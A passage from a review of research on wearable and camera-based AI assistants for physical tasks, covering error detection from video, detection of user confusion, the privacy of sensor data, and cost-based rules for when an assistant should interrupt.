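Users probably need to hear about slips more than any other error, because a slip by definition leaves the step's goal unmet. The model missed eight of the 19 slips, and nearly half of its slip alarms were wrong. An alternative design found only six. It used separate models to identify the step, find its start and end, and judge the action. When the earlier models made an error, the last one could judge the wrong stretch of video or compare it with the wrong instruction. The design's score for slips rose from 37.5% to 54.5% when the researchers counted only the cases where the earlier models were right. Judging an action therefore depends heavily on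 knowing which step the user is attempting.

The system also found 97.8% of the omitted steps, but only after the video ended, by listing the steps it hadn't detected. During the task, it can't distinguish a skipped step from one that the user will do later. The test was also limited to 58 recordings of the same five recipes as the training videos, and included no live users.

Scores are much lower for systems that haven't seen examples of the task or that must handle more varied work. Ozsoy and colleagues used models without special training and let them see the whole recording before deciding. Their best model had an F1 of 41.0% on EgoPER, slightly better than the 39.0% of the best specially trained system they compared it with. It scored 17.9% on CaptainCook4D, which has 24 recipes and longer videos. They calculated F1 differently, so their 41.0% isn't directly comparable with the 84.1%.

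Wen and colleagues show that some earlier tests were flawed. In a common test, researchers cut each recording at its first mistake and check whether the system labels the last segment as wrong. Since every cut recording ends in a mistake, a program can get a perfect score without looking at the video, by marking two events at fixed times and calling the second a mistake. The test also excludes everything after the first mistake, and in one large collection of assembly videos, 73% of mistakes came after an earlier one.

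The PROVIA paper's own test used complete recordings and limited how many false alarms a system could raise. It also included simple rules based only on a step's timing or number, not on the video. The table gives the share of mistakes found by PROVIA and by the best of these rules. HoloAssist, the second collection of recordings, covers both everyday and technical tasks.

| False alarms allowed | CaptainCook4D: PROVIA | CaptainCook4D: best blind rule | HoloAssist: PROVIA | HoloAssist: best blind rule |
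|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every 10 minutes | 15.4% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 1 every 2 minutes | 60.0% | 53.2% | 12.4% | 5.8% |
| 1 every minute | 83.9% | 82.6% | 21.0% | 13.9% |

With one false alarm allowed per minute, PROVIA found 83.9% of the mistakes in the cooking videos, only slightly more than the 82.6% found by a rule that didn't use the video. Nearly a third of the steps in those test videos contain a mistake, so a system that raises frequent alarms will catch many of them by luck. In HoloAssist, where only about one step in 19 contains a mistake, PROVIA clearly beat the rules that didn't use the video but missed most of the mistakes.

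PROVIA is a small system without a language model, and Wen and colleagues did not test a large video-language model under the same limits. A large model would probably do better, particularly if it had the instructions to compare against. But this test is closer than the others to what a user would experience, because it counts both mistakes the system doesn't mention and interruptions when nothing is wrong.

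### Steps that a camera cannot judge

Some errors will remain hard to detect even for much better models, because the video doesn't contain the necessary information. For example, a camera can show a screwdriver turning and then stopping, but usually not whether the screw is tight, because a tight screw and a slightly loose one look the same. A model could learn how many turns people normally make, but the right number depends on the screw's length and the condition of the thread.

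Many ordinary steps have the same problem:

| Step | What the video may show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a screw | The screw head lies flat against the surface | Whether the screw is tight or has stripped the thread |
| Heat the wax to a set temperature | Melted wax in a pan | How hot the wax is |
| Add a teaspoon of salt | White grains falling into the bowl | Whether they are salt or sugar |
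| Set the microwave to 30 seconds | A finger near the buttons | Which button the user pressed |
| Glue two parts together | The parts touching | Whether the glue has set |

A better camera or angle could solve the problem with the microwave button, but not the others. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) notes that first-person video often has a poor view because the wearer's head moves and their hands cover the work. But even a perfect picture would not show how tight a screw is.

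Comparing models with human viewers gives a rough idea of how much the video leaves out. *EgoErrorVQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,857 clips of people cooking, doing handicrafts, pitching tents and assembling toy cars. Models and people were given the instructions and the step to judge, and had to say whether it contained an error and of what type. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 of 20.8%, compared with 73.1% for people. No model identified an equipment failure, although there were few examples. The models were old and most saw only 8 to 32 frames of each clip, so current ones would probably narrow the gap. But people also had a recall of only 65.5%, so they failed to identify about a third of the errors. They may have confused some types of error with others, but they probably also lacked information that the person doing the task had.

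Other sensors can supply some of the missing information. A thermometer can measure the wax's temperature, and a torque screwdriver can measure how tightly the user has turned the screw. A microphone might pick up the click of a part locking into place. Ye and colleagues also suggest connected appliances and smell sensors. But each of these works for only a few kinds of step, and most kitchens and toolboxes don't have them.

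An assistant can at least avoid marking unverified actions as complete. None of RegulAR's four statuses covers an action that the user has carried out but nobody has checked, so RegulAR marks a screw that only looks finished as "complete". A separate status, such as "attempted, tightness unknown", would let the user carry on while recording the uncertainty. If the shelf later wobbles, the assistant could suggest checking that screw first.

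## How confusion shows in behaviour and how it is detected

Video often shows that a user is unsure. They may pick up a part and put it back, or look at the instructions for the third time. Several research groups have built software that detects confusion from gaze, head and hand movement, timing and speech. This software doesn't need a description of the finished object, so it could help with steps that are hard to judge from video, such as tightening a screw. Its accuracy varies widely between studies, partly because researchers define confusion in different ways.

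### What counts as confusion

Stiber and colleagues define confusion as being stuck and needing help. Li, Kelleher and Ross (2022), in *Detecting Interlocutor Confusion in Situated Human-Avatar Dialogue*, define it more broadly as a mental state in which a person meets obstacles in the flow of an interaction. The person usually wants to resolve the problem, but may become frustrated or give up if it lasts. Their group's follow-up, *Invoking and identifying task-oriented interlocutor confusion in human-robot interaction* (2023), divides confusion into a productive stage, in which people know they are confused and are working on the problem, and an unproductive stage, in which they can't resolve it and may lose interest.

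Other researchers study hesitation and struggle, which are closely related to confusion. *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Wen and Miller, 2025) separates confusion, where the task is unclear, from hesitation, where a person understands the task but delays a decision. By that definition, the SIGMA user who asked what the pin line was would be confused, while someone choosing between two capsules might only be hesitating. *From Detection to Anticipation* (Feng, Wray and Mayol-Cuevas, 2025) detects struggle, meaning visible difficulty such as hesitant hands, long pauses or repeated attempts. People can struggle without being confused, for example when they know what to do but the lid is stiff.

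To train and test a detector, researchers also need labels that mark when people were confused. One method is to make a task confusing and label everything the person does during it as confusion. Li and colleagues, for instance, gave participants word problems with no definite answer. One said that a playground held 66 people, including 28 girls, boys and teachers, and asked how many were teachers. But participants found these problems no more confusing than clear ones, rating them 3.09 and 3.10 out of 5 for confusion. Only the maths problems differed significantly, with ratings of 4.38 for the confusing ones and 3.00 for the clear ones.

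Li and colleagues conclude that people aren't always aware of being confused. But some of the problems may not have confused participants, since a person who sees at once that information is missing isn't stuck. Participants also gave their ratings after all the tasks, so they may have misremembered.

Asking people about each moment avoids some of these problems. Wen and Miller had participants watch recordings of their own sessions and mark when they had been confused. These reports can include confusion that nobody else could see, but not confusion the participants didn't notice themselves.

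Observers can also judge the video. For *Are you Struggling?* (2024), an expert and a group of online workers rated clips of 73 people assembling pipes, pitching tents or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Observers can label only what they can see, so a detector trained on their labels learns to reproduce their judgements. The labels can also be imprecise in time, because a clip labelled "confused" may contain only a second or two of confused behaviour.

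### How behaviour becomes data

Where people look is one of the most useful signals in a guided task, because they have to divide their attention between the instructions and the work. *Towards automated hesitation detection during support-system enhanced industrial assembly* (2024) describes people assembling a product with help from a robot arm. When the robot gave little support, they found the step harder and looked back at the instruction screen more often. In *States of Confusion* (2021), Hosp, Su Yin and colleagues used eye and head tracking to study surgeons' confusion during keyhole joint surgery.

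A confused user may hover between two parts or try the same action several times. A long pause can also be a sign, though it means more on a step that normally takes five seconds than on one that takes a minute. Speech can be the clearest sign, as when a user holds up a part and asks, "This one?", but a "hmm" may only mean that someone is concentrating. *Multimodal Modeling of Task-Mediated Confusion* (Mince, Rhomberg and colleagues, 2022) found that people's words and faces were the best predictors of confusion, while the sound of their voices added little.

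A classifier needs these signals as numbers. Wen and Miller recorded 24 people answering two-choice questions in a virtual-reality headset, and turned their movements into features as follows:

1. The headset and two hand controllers each report a position (three numbers) and an orientation (four numbers) 72 times a second.
2. The software takes a two-second window, which contains 144 readings of each number.
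3. It replaces the readings of each number with their minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. With seven numbers from each of three devices, this gives 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 features.
4. It puts all the features on a common scale, so that the choice of units doesn't affect their weight.
5. It moves the window forward by half a second and repeats the calculation.

Suppose a user holds one hand still over a tray while looking back and forth between the tray and the instructions. The standard deviation of the hand's position will be small and that of the head's orientation large. A classifier can learn to associate this combination with confusion, but someone calmly checking a part number might produce the same values. A two-second window of data can't show that the user has been on the step for a minute, so the software has to supply the time spent on the step as a separate feature.

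The best models in this study performed about as well as people who watched the recordings with the questions hidden. However, Wen and Miller trained the models on the first 70% of each person's session and tested them on the rest. The models therefore already had examples of how each person moved, and a new user would be a harder test.

### Confusion during physical tasks

Stiber and colleagues come closest to the situation of an assistant guiding someone through a physical task. They compared people's gaze, head pose and hand movements during periods with and without confusion, then built several detectors from different combinations of information:

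- **Behavioural features** describe how the user's eyes, head and hands move.
- **Length of time** helps to distinguish a short pause from a long one.
- **Instruction embeddings** are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the instruction. With them, a detector can allow for the fact that people behave differently when reading a label and when fitting a part.
- **Egocentric video** shows the objects as well as the hands. To process it, the researchers used deep networks such as V-JEPA, which learns general patterns from large amounts of video.

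The deep networks detected confusion well from the full video. Simpler models using the lighter behavioural features performed about as well, even on tasks outside their training data. This would make a detector easy to add to a headset assistant such as SIGMA, which already tracks gaze, hands and head pose in three dimensions.

The features may carry over to new tasks because they describe the person more than the objects. Someone comparing two parts looks back and forth between them, whether the parts belong to a coffee machine or a skateboard. A video network could learn that a certain part often confuses people, which wouldn't help with a task that uses different parts.

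Video may still help despite this result. Large networks need many examples, and labelled recordings of confusion are scarce. A current video-language model also has general knowledge that V-JEPA lacked, and might recognise that the user is holding the wrong part. Video isn't necessarily too slow either, since Feng and colleagues ran their whole pipeline at about 20 frames a second on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017.

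### How well detectors transfer to new activities

Feng and colleagues tested transfer on a much larger scale using their own dataset, *EvoStruggle* (2025). It contains nearly 62 hours of video in which 76 people tied knots, folded origami, solved tangram puzzles and shuffled cards, doing each task five times. The labels mark 5,385 periods of struggle. The detector had to judge each moment using only the video up to that point. The scores below are average precision, adjusted so that guessing scores about 50%.

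| Activity | Time spent struggling | Score when trained on the same activity | Score when trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origami | 25% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Shuffling cards | 29% | 73.9% | 55.4% |
| Tying knots | 42% | 74.1% | 64.1% |
| Tangram | 49% | 75.9% | 63.6% |

When the detector had trained on other knots but not the one it was tested on, it scored between 71 and 75%, nearly as well as when it had trained on all of them. Its score fell much more when the whole activity was new, and for card shuffling it was barely better than guessing. So how well a detector works on "unseen tasks" depends on how different they are from the tasks it trained on. One trained on people assembling furniture might detect confusion when someone builds a new kind of shelf, but not when they follow a recipe.

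The researchers also had the detector predict struggle up to two seconds ahead. With all four activities combined, it scored 76.3%, compared with 78.5% for detecting struggle as it happened. This is weak evidence that the detector can give early warning, because the periods of struggle in this dataset lasted somewhere between 10 and 20 seconds on average. A program that assumed the next two seconds would be like the present would usually be right.

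Muragi, Tsuji and Fujinami (2024), in *A System for Assembly-Work-Confusion Recognition based on Gaze and Hand Positional Information*, also tried to identify the kind of confusion. Their system used hand positions and the way the worker's gaze moved between places to distinguish five classes: no confusion, weak or strong confusion while searching for a part, and weak or strong confusion about where to mount it.

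The system reached an F1 score of 0.529 when it classified in stages and 0.511 when it chose among all five classes at once. Guessing among five equally common classes would score about 0.2, so the hand and gaze data were useful. But a score near 0.5 still means many wrong labels, so an assistant might explain how to mount a part that the worker was still looking for. The prototype could decline to classify uncertain cases, which reduces such mistakes but leaves some confused workers without help.

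### Confusing people on purpose

In Li and colleagues' study, 19 people at home spoke to an animated character that a researcher secretly controlled. Software estimated emotion, head angle and gaze from the video. It labelled 35% of the frames from the confusing tasks as anger, disgust, fear or sadness, compared with 24% of those from the clear tasks. Participants also turned their heads less during the confusing tasks, and their gaze angles varied more.

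These differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated more than 700 video frames from 19 people as independent observations. Frames from the same person resemble each other, so the evidence is much weaker than the test results imply.

*Transferring Studies Across Embodiments* (Li and Ross, 2022) describes how the same group repeated the experiment with 29 people and a humanoid robot called Pepper. Gaze again differed between confusing and clear tasks, but head pose did not. The emotion software labelled 79% of the frames from the confusing tasks as fear, and 78% of those from the clear tasks. Most participants said they enjoyed talking to the robot, so they were probably not afraid. The lighting or camera angle may have caused these errors, and an assistant that used the software in a kitchen could make the same mistake.

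The 2023 follow-up was larger and better controlled, with 81 participants and only word problems. Each person had four clear conversations with Pepper, then four confusing ones. For half the participants, the robot offered help after two wrong answers and explained the problem slowly, step by step. For the others, it repeated the question at the same speed until they wanted to give up. The researchers found significant differences in behaviour, using measures that included gaze, head pose, facial emotion, silence and speech.

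This time, the participants' own ratings agreed closely with the intended level of confusion. They rated each conversation straight after it ended, which may explain why the result differs from the earlier one. The researchers always put the confusing conversations last so that confusion wouldn't carry over into the clear tasks. Tiredness or boredom could therefore have caused some of the differences in behaviour.

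### How much a pause reveals

*Are You Sure?* (Scherf, Gasche et al., 2024) compared different signals of uncertainty on the same 2,334 answers. A person, a robot or a tablet gave 27 participants choices, such as which of two fruits was heavier, and participants rated their certainty after each answer. The researchers extracted 173 features from the video and sound between the end of the question and one second after the answer began. Ten other people judged the same recordings. The researchers tested each detector on a person whose data was not used to train it.

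| Evidence used | Agreed with the participant's own rating |
|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 56.3% |
| Head movement | 60.3% |
| Gaze | 61.2% |
| Sound of the voice | 62.5% |
| All four of these | 65.8% |
| Human observers, from video and sound | 69.6% |
| Response time alone | 71.3% |
| Response time with the other four | 72.5% |

Uncertain answers took 2.98 seconds on average, and certain answers took 1.69 seconds. A detector that used only this delay did about as well as the best combination of signals, and the difference was not statistically significant.

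The best combination multiplied probabilities from two classifiers, one using response time and the other using everything else. If the first gives a 70% chance that the person is uncertain and the second gives 60%, the products are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for "uncertain" and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for "certain". Dividing 0.42 by the total of 0.54 gives a 78% chance of uncertainty, which is higher than either estimate because the method treats them as independent evidence.

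Confusion would be harder for an assistant to detect in a kitchen or workshop. A question has a clear end, and a long pause after it probably means doubt. During a physical step, the user might be slow because the glue is thick, so the software would have to compare the delay with how long that step usually takes.

Scherf and colleagues also rescaled each feature using the person's lowest and highest values in the whole session, including values from later answers. An assistant meeting a new user wouldn't have those values, so it would probably do worse at first.

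### When people notice a problem but don't show it

Detection can fail completely when people don't show their reactions. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each had six conversations about recipes with a robot called Furhat. The robot followed a script that included interruptions, irrelevant remarks, and too much or too little information. After each reply to the robot, participants pressed a button to report whether what it had said was a mistake or inappropriate. They reported a problem in 27% of 2,600 exchanges.

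The researchers trained a range of models to identify those exchanges from the participants' faces. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen problem exchange above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model scored 0.48.

The same method scored an AUC of 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused or neutral. It classified 69.7% of the clips correctly, but about 70% of them showed confusion, so labelling every clip "confused" would have done as well. The AUC is therefore better evidence than the accuracy that the method could recognise an exaggerated expression.

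People did no better on the real conversations. Seventeen raters watched 20 silent clips, six of which showed an exchange that the participant had reported as a problem. They were right 56% of the time on average, and agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. The best rater got 70% right, the same score as answering "no mistake" every time. Janssens and colleagues conclude that users often notice a problem without communicating it.

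Other studies of robots are more encouraging. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) reports that people look, speak and move differently when a robot makes an error, and that their response depends on how serious the error is. *Adapting Robot's Explanation for Failures Based on Observed Human Behavior* (2025) predicts whether a robot's explanation of a failure will confuse people, based on how they react to the failure.

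The type of error probably accounts for some of the disagreement. An irrelevant remark about a recipe had no consequences for Janssens and colleagues' participants, who weren't cooking. They also had a button for reporting mistakes, so they had less need to frown. Someone who can't fit a part has to stop working, and that pause will be visible even if their expression doesn't change. The study is a strong argument against relying on facial expressions, but a weaker one against using hand movements and timing to detect confusion.

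### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if confusion is rare. Suppose users are confused in 5% of two-second windows, and a detector is right 90% of the time both when they are confused and when they aren't. In 1,000 windows:

- 50 contain confusion, and the detector raises an alarm in 45 of them.
- 950 contain no confusion, but the detector raises an alarm in 95 of them.

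Of the 140 alarms, only 45 (about 32%) are correct. A ten-minute session with 300 such windows would produce about 28 false alarms, or nearly three a minute.

In general, if *b* is the share of windows with confusion, *h* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of other windows that trigger a false alarm, then:

share of alarms that are correct = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

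The same detector therefore looks much better on a task where people are often in difficulty:

| Windows with confusion | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 25%, like struggle in origami | 75% |
| 49%, like struggle in tangram puzzles | 90% |

Feng and colleagues' scores don't reflect this problem, because their adjustment treats struggle and its absence as equally common. Current detectors are also less accurate than the one in the example. If a detector were right 73% of the time whether or not users were confused, which is close to what Scherf and colleagues achieved, only about one alarm in eight would be correct when users were confused in 5% of windows.

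An assistant could wait for alarms in two consecutive windows before responding. If the errors were independent and confusion lasted through both windows, the example detector would catch 81% of the confusion and raise false alarms 1% of the time. About 81% of its alarms would be correct. In practice, someone reading a long label may look confused in both windows, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also delays help, and how many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the assistant does.

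### Why silent errors escape these detectors

Confusion and error often occur separately. Feng and colleagues point out that a person can struggle without making a mistake, or confidently carry out the wrong step. In the second case, the person shows no signs of confusion for a detector to pick up.

A cook who trusts a wrong instruction to bake at 250°C turns the dial without pausing and goes on to the next step. Their gaze, hand movements and timing are the same as if the instruction had been correct. Making a confusion detector more sensitive won't help, because this cook shows no sign of confusion and the change will add false alarms elsewhere. The same is true of someone who misunderstands an instruction but is sure they understood it.

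Some users hesitate before accepting wrong advice, as in the study of 77 people working with an unreliable language model. A detector might catch this hesitation, and the assistant could then check its own instruction as well as ask whether the user understood it. But as people come to trust an assistant, they will probably hesitate less, making its remaining errors harder to detect from their behaviour.

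Confusion can also appear long after the error that caused it. A user who seats an insert upside down may work confidently for three more steps, then get stuck when the cover won't close. An assistant that detects confusion at this point is correct, but repeating the instruction for the cover won't solve the problem, because the user made the error in an earlier step.

### Differences between people and cultures

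People differ widely in how they show doubt, which averages can hide. For one of Scherf and colleagues' participants, the software was right 82% of the time using facial expressions alone, but only 63% of the time using response time. For another, it was right 89% of the time using response time and 47% using facial expressions. Human observers also tended to have trouble reading the same people as the software did.

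An assistant could learn each user's normal behaviour, as Scherf and colleagues suggest. It would need examples of that person both confused and not confused, which it could get by occasionally asking whether they are confused. It may also need to update what it has learned as a beginner improves. In Feng and colleagues' origami task, detectors trained on people's fifth attempts scored more than 20% lower than those trained on first attempts, probably because people had little trouble by the fifth.

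There is much less evidence on cultural differences. The 81 people in the 2023 Pepper study came from 21 countries, fewer than four from each on average, which is too few to compare nationalities. Many participants in the other studies were university students. People from different cultures probably vary in how openly they show difficulty, especially to a stranger or at work, but we can't tell from these studies by how much.

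Language may also cause false alarms. The robot spoke English, but 36 of those 81 participants were not native speakers. A long silence from one of them could mean that they were confused by the problem or just translating it. A detector tuned on native speakers might interrupt non-native speakers more often, even if they were no more confused.

### What the sensors reveal about the user

Reading facial expressions probably intrudes the most on privacy for the least benefit. A headset's outward-facing camera doesn't normally record the wearer's face, so an assistant would need a second camera pointed at them. Yet faces were the weakest signal in Scherf and colleagues' experiment and useless in the robot conversations. Response time was the strongest signal, and measuring it requires no images. Gaze tracking is more useful than facial expressions in physical work, but it also records what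 catches a person's attention, which in a home could include a letter or a packet of medicine.

Removing the video doesn't make the data anonymous. Wen and Miller cite research in which head and hand movements were enough to identify a person among tens of thousands of headset users. They took their 105 features from that research, so the features that help detect confusion can also identify the wearer.

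The detector's output is sensitive too, particularly at work. Muragi and colleagues want to identify each worker's skill level so that a system can help those who need it. An employer could use the same information to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Workers who knew this might hide their confusion, which would make the detector less accurate and leave them without help.

Processing the signals on the headset and deleting them after a few seconds would reduce these risks. But an assistant that adapts to each user has to keep some record of how that person behaves, so making it more accurate may reduce the user's privacy.

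Users may also underestimate how much an assistant records. In a study by Scherf and colleagues, participants rated how observed they felt at 5.04 out of 7 with a human questioner, 3.15 with a robot and 2.63 with a tablet, although the same webcam and microphone recorded them every time.

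## When an assistant should interrupt

An assistant that detects a possible error can stay silent, ask a question or give a warning. Staying silent may let the error happen, but speaking distracts the user, often when nothing is wrong. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how software can make this choice by comparing the expected harm of each option. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software can start an exchange.

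His example was LookOut, a program that used the text of an email to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. If the chance was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, the program opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. In between, it asked the user before doing so.

### Comparing the costs

The same reasoning applies to a warning in a guided task. It needs four quantities:

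- *p* is the chance that the user has made an error or is about to make one.
- *L* is the loss if the error goes uncorrected, measured here in the user's time.
- *r* is the chance that speaking prevents this loss.
- *k* is the cost of the interruption.

Staying silent costs *p* × *L* on average. Speaking costs *k*, plus the loss from errors that happen anyway, which is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Speaking is therefore cheaper when:

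*p* × *r* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a warning prevents an error 80% of the time and takes the user 10 seconds. If fixing the error would mean spending a minute unscrewing and refitting a part, the assistant should speak when *p*, the probability of the error, is above 10 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 21%. If it would mean spending 20 minutes baking a new cake, the threshold is 10 ÷ (0.8 × 1,200), or about 1%. An assistant that uses one threshold for every step will interrupt too often in the first case or too rarely in the second.

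The threshold for interrupting also depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. The threshold is lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

### Asking instead of warning

The rule above treats every interruption as equally harmful, but a false warning can do more harm than a justified one. Someone wrongly told that they left out the oil may stop to check, or add it twice. Asking "Have you added the oil?" does less harm when nothing is wrong, but it also prevents fewer errors because some users will mistakenly say yes.

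In an invented example, an error would waste 5 minutes. A question takes 5 seconds and prevents 60% of errors. A warning prevents 80%, but takes 10 seconds if there is an error and 40 seconds if there isn't, because the user searches for an error that doesn't exist. The table gives the average time lost with each choice, in seconds.

| Chance of an error | Silence | Question | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
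| 2% | 6 | 7 | 41 |
| 20% | 60 | 29 | 46 |
| 60% | 180 | 77 | 58 |

Silence is best when the chance is below about 3%, a question is best from there to 39%, and a warning is best above that. Horvitz's method gives two thresholds of this kind, and LookOut let users set them directly.

A question disrupts the user even less if they can ignore it. LookOut waited for an answer and withdrew its offer if none came. It waited longer if the user seemed likely to want the service or said something like "hmm".

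### Before, during or after the step

As an assistant waits, it gathers more evidence and estimates *p* better, but *r* falls because there is less time to prevent the error.

Before a step, the assistant knows only how often people get that step wrong. A reminder can still prevent the error, but most users who hear it would have done the step correctly anyway. During the step, the user's movements may show what they are about to do, and a fast enough warning can still stop a mistake. Afterwards the evidence is strongest, but a warning helps only if the user can still repair the error. A cook who forgets to oil the pan needs a reminder before the egg goes in, whereas someone who forgets to clean a coffee machine's steam wand can still do it when the assistant notices.

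### PrISM-Observer: predicting the time to a step

Arakawa, Yakura and Goel (2024), in *PrISM-Observer*, added reminders to their smartwatch tracker. The system predicts how long it will be until the user reaches a chosen step:

1. The tracker gives a probability for each step that the user might be on now.
2. For each of those steps, the software lists the possible routes to the chosen step. Recorded sessions show how likely each route is and how long it usually takes.
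3. The software averages these times, weighted by their probabilities, and measures how widely they are spread.
4. When the spread is small enough and the average is stable, it starts a timer.
5. For a reminder, the timer ends 15 seconds before the predicted moment and the assistant says "Don't forget to" do the step. For a check, it ends 15 seconds after that moment, and the assistant asks "Have you done" it, but only if the watch has not detected the step.

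The spread matters because an average can be misleading. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a cook is heating the pan and will add oil in 20 seconds, and a 20% chance that they are still washing their hands and will add it in 120 seconds. The average is 40 seconds, which is wrong in both cases, so the software should wait for more evidence.

Checks work well for steps that the watch detects reliably, such as washing hands. If the watch often misses a step, the assistant would often ask about something the user has already done, so a reminder is safer. The researchers also used a reminder for the oil, because adding it late doesn't help.

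They tested the predictions on recorded sessions and compared them with predictions that used only the usual timing of each step.

| Task | Sessions | Average error without sensors | Average error with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wound care | 23 | 26.8 seconds | 24.1 seconds |
| Making a latte | 22 | 50.1 seconds | 22.3 seconds |
| Cooking an egg and a sausage | 17 | 119.5 seconds | 61.5 seconds |

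The sensors helped most where people could choose the order of the steps. But predictions in the cooking task were still off by a minute on average, four times the 15-second margin, so many reminders would come far too early or after the step.

Ten people then cooked the egg and sausage with the live system. Each chose which of five steps they wanted help with, and the researchers asked them to skip some of the steps that had checks. In 22 of 25 cases, the assistant correctly asked about a skipped step or stayed silent about a completed one. Participants rated the timing of 20 of the 27 messages at least 5 out of 7. These results are encouraging for a watch that identifies individual steps correctly only about half the time. But participants skipped steps far more often than they would in an ordinary kitchen, so the study can't show how many of the assistant's questions would be unnecessary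 in daily use.

### TRAFA: warning during the action

*TRAFA* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that comes about a second before an error. Participants saw the names of seven colours for one second, then had to stack seven Duplo blocks in that order from memory. A camera above the table tracked their hands, and a small neural network predicted the next second of movement from the previous second. The system gave a warning if the network predicted that the hand would enter the building area and the last block the person had touched was the wrong one.

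The researchers chose not to count touching or moving a wrong block as an error. People often handle parts while they think, and warning them each time would interrupt normal work.

Twenty people completed 280 trials in total, with no feedback, feedback after a wrong placement, or a warning before one. The feedback was played as sound, shown on a screen, or both, and the format did not significantly affect the results of the early warnings.

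| | No feedback | Feedback after the error | Warning before the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials without a wrong placement | 12.5% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| Changes needed to correct the order | 2.70 | 2.06 | 0.74 |
| Alerts per trial | – | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Time per trial | 33.1 seconds | 47.1 seconds | 46.9 seconds |

The success rates exaggerate the difference between early and late feedback. A trial counted as a failure after one wrong placement, even if the person corrected it, so feedback that came after a mistake could not make the trial a success. The number of changes needed is a fairer comparison, and people who got early warnings still needed far fewer.

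The warning probably helped partly because it included the correct colour. Someone who had forgotten the order could move any block towards the base and learn which one to use. In a real task, an assistant can also name the right part, but it could do so before the user reaches for anything.

People who received early warnings took about 14 seconds longer than those with no feedback and made about two fewer errors, which is about 7 extra seconds per error avoided. That is too long for toy blocks, which take only a moment to pull apart, but worthwhile when the user is about to glue parts together.

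In a separate test on 19 recordings, 99.1% of the system's predictions about the next block were correct, and it predicted 86.9% of placements. A simple rule, that people will place whatever block they touch, was correct 96.0% of the time and predicted 78.7% of placements. The colour of a block and the direction of a hand are unusually good clues to what someone will do next. Predicting that someone will overtighten a screw would be much harder, because the hand is already in the right place.

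### How three assistants decide to speak

Other systems decide when to speak by tracking the whole task. *ProcAgent* (Zahid, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a furniture assembly assistant that looks for conflicts between what the camera shows and the required order of steps. A small, fast model estimates what the user is doing from the video. When that estimate would change the record of progress, a larger vision-language model checks a few frames.

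If the larger model doesn't detect the action, the assistant drops the suggestion and stays silent. If the model detects the action and the order is correct, the software updates the record without speaking. The assistant speaks when the model detects an action that the order doesn't allow, such as turning over a table with only one leg attached. It asks the user what is happening before giving a correction.

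*Pro²Assist* times its messages by the user's progress, whether or not anything is wrong. Its model estimates which step the user is on and whether they have just started, are midway through, are about to finish or are changing steps. The model is trained to explain a step at the start and suggest the next one near the end. If the estimate hasn't changed since the last one, the assistant shows no new message, which reduced perceived intrusiveness by more than half.

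The model decided correctly whether to speak 86.9% of the time on the researchers' own dataset, and 75.3% of the time in live recordings of tasks not in its training data. However, it has no explicit error detection, so a user who does a step wrongly but at a normal pace would get the next instruction.

*Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, ProactiveCoach, which decides every two seconds whether to speak. It can give guidance at three levels of detail: phases, steps and actions. In a recipe, a phase might be making the sauce, a step within it might be chopping the onions, and an action might be peeling one onion. ProactiveCoach gives new guidance at each level when the previous item at that level ends.

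One model was better at judging when to speak after training on all three levels than after training on steps alone. Its score for step-level guidance, which combines correct speech and correct silence, was 72.3 out of 100, compared with 64.5. This makes sense because seeing a step's last action end is good evidence that the step is finished.

The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the moments that called for silence all came from the middle part of a phase, step or action. It left out the difficult moments near the end, when someone has nearly finished but wants to do a little more, and an assistant is most likely to move on too early.

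### When the user rejects the assistant's reading

ProcAgent treats the user as the final authority. If the user says the table isn't ready to turn over, the assistant explains which earlier step to finish. If the user says the assistant is mistaken, it drops the warning, leaves its record unchanged and keeps watching. Zahid and colleagues chose this because the camera model can be wrong, and because users sometimes have good reasons to change the order.

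A user can also be wrongly confident that all four legs are secure. They will then reject a correct warning, and the error will remain. Leaving the record unchanged is right if the model misread the latest action, but not if the software missed a leg that the user attached earlier. In that case the record is still a leg short, and later correct actions may conflict with it too. Users can fix this by starting a correction, in which ProcAgent asks about each earlier step in turn.

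The researchers tested whether asking for confirmation helped, using 15 recorded assembly sessions. The software correctly judged whether an action was in the right order 39.4% of the time without confirmation and 72.8% with it. But the people in the recordings made no ordering errors, and a program simulated the user, intervening only when the software was wrong. The result shows how much reliable answers could help the software correct its own misreadings, though it doesn't show that asking would catch users' errors.

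The other systems give the user less say. Pro²Assist relies on later estimates to correct earlier ones. When one participant reached for the cinnamon, it first identified the action as reaching for the banana slices beside it, then corrected itself when the participant picked up the cinnamon. ProactiveCoach lets users ask for more or less detail, and a small language model selects the level to display, but this doesn't change the system's estimate of what they have done. In their tests, Lee and colleagues supplied the correct earlier guidance at every moment, so they did not measure whether the system recovers from its own mistakes.

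Users couldn't correct PrISM-Observer either. One participant cooked the sausage first while the software assumed she had started with the egg, so its messages came much too early for the whole session. She said she had wanted to tell it. Arakawa suggests that an assistant should state the step it has assumed. That would help here, since a user who hears "If you are cooking the egg" learns at once what to correct.

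### What the cost rule leaves out

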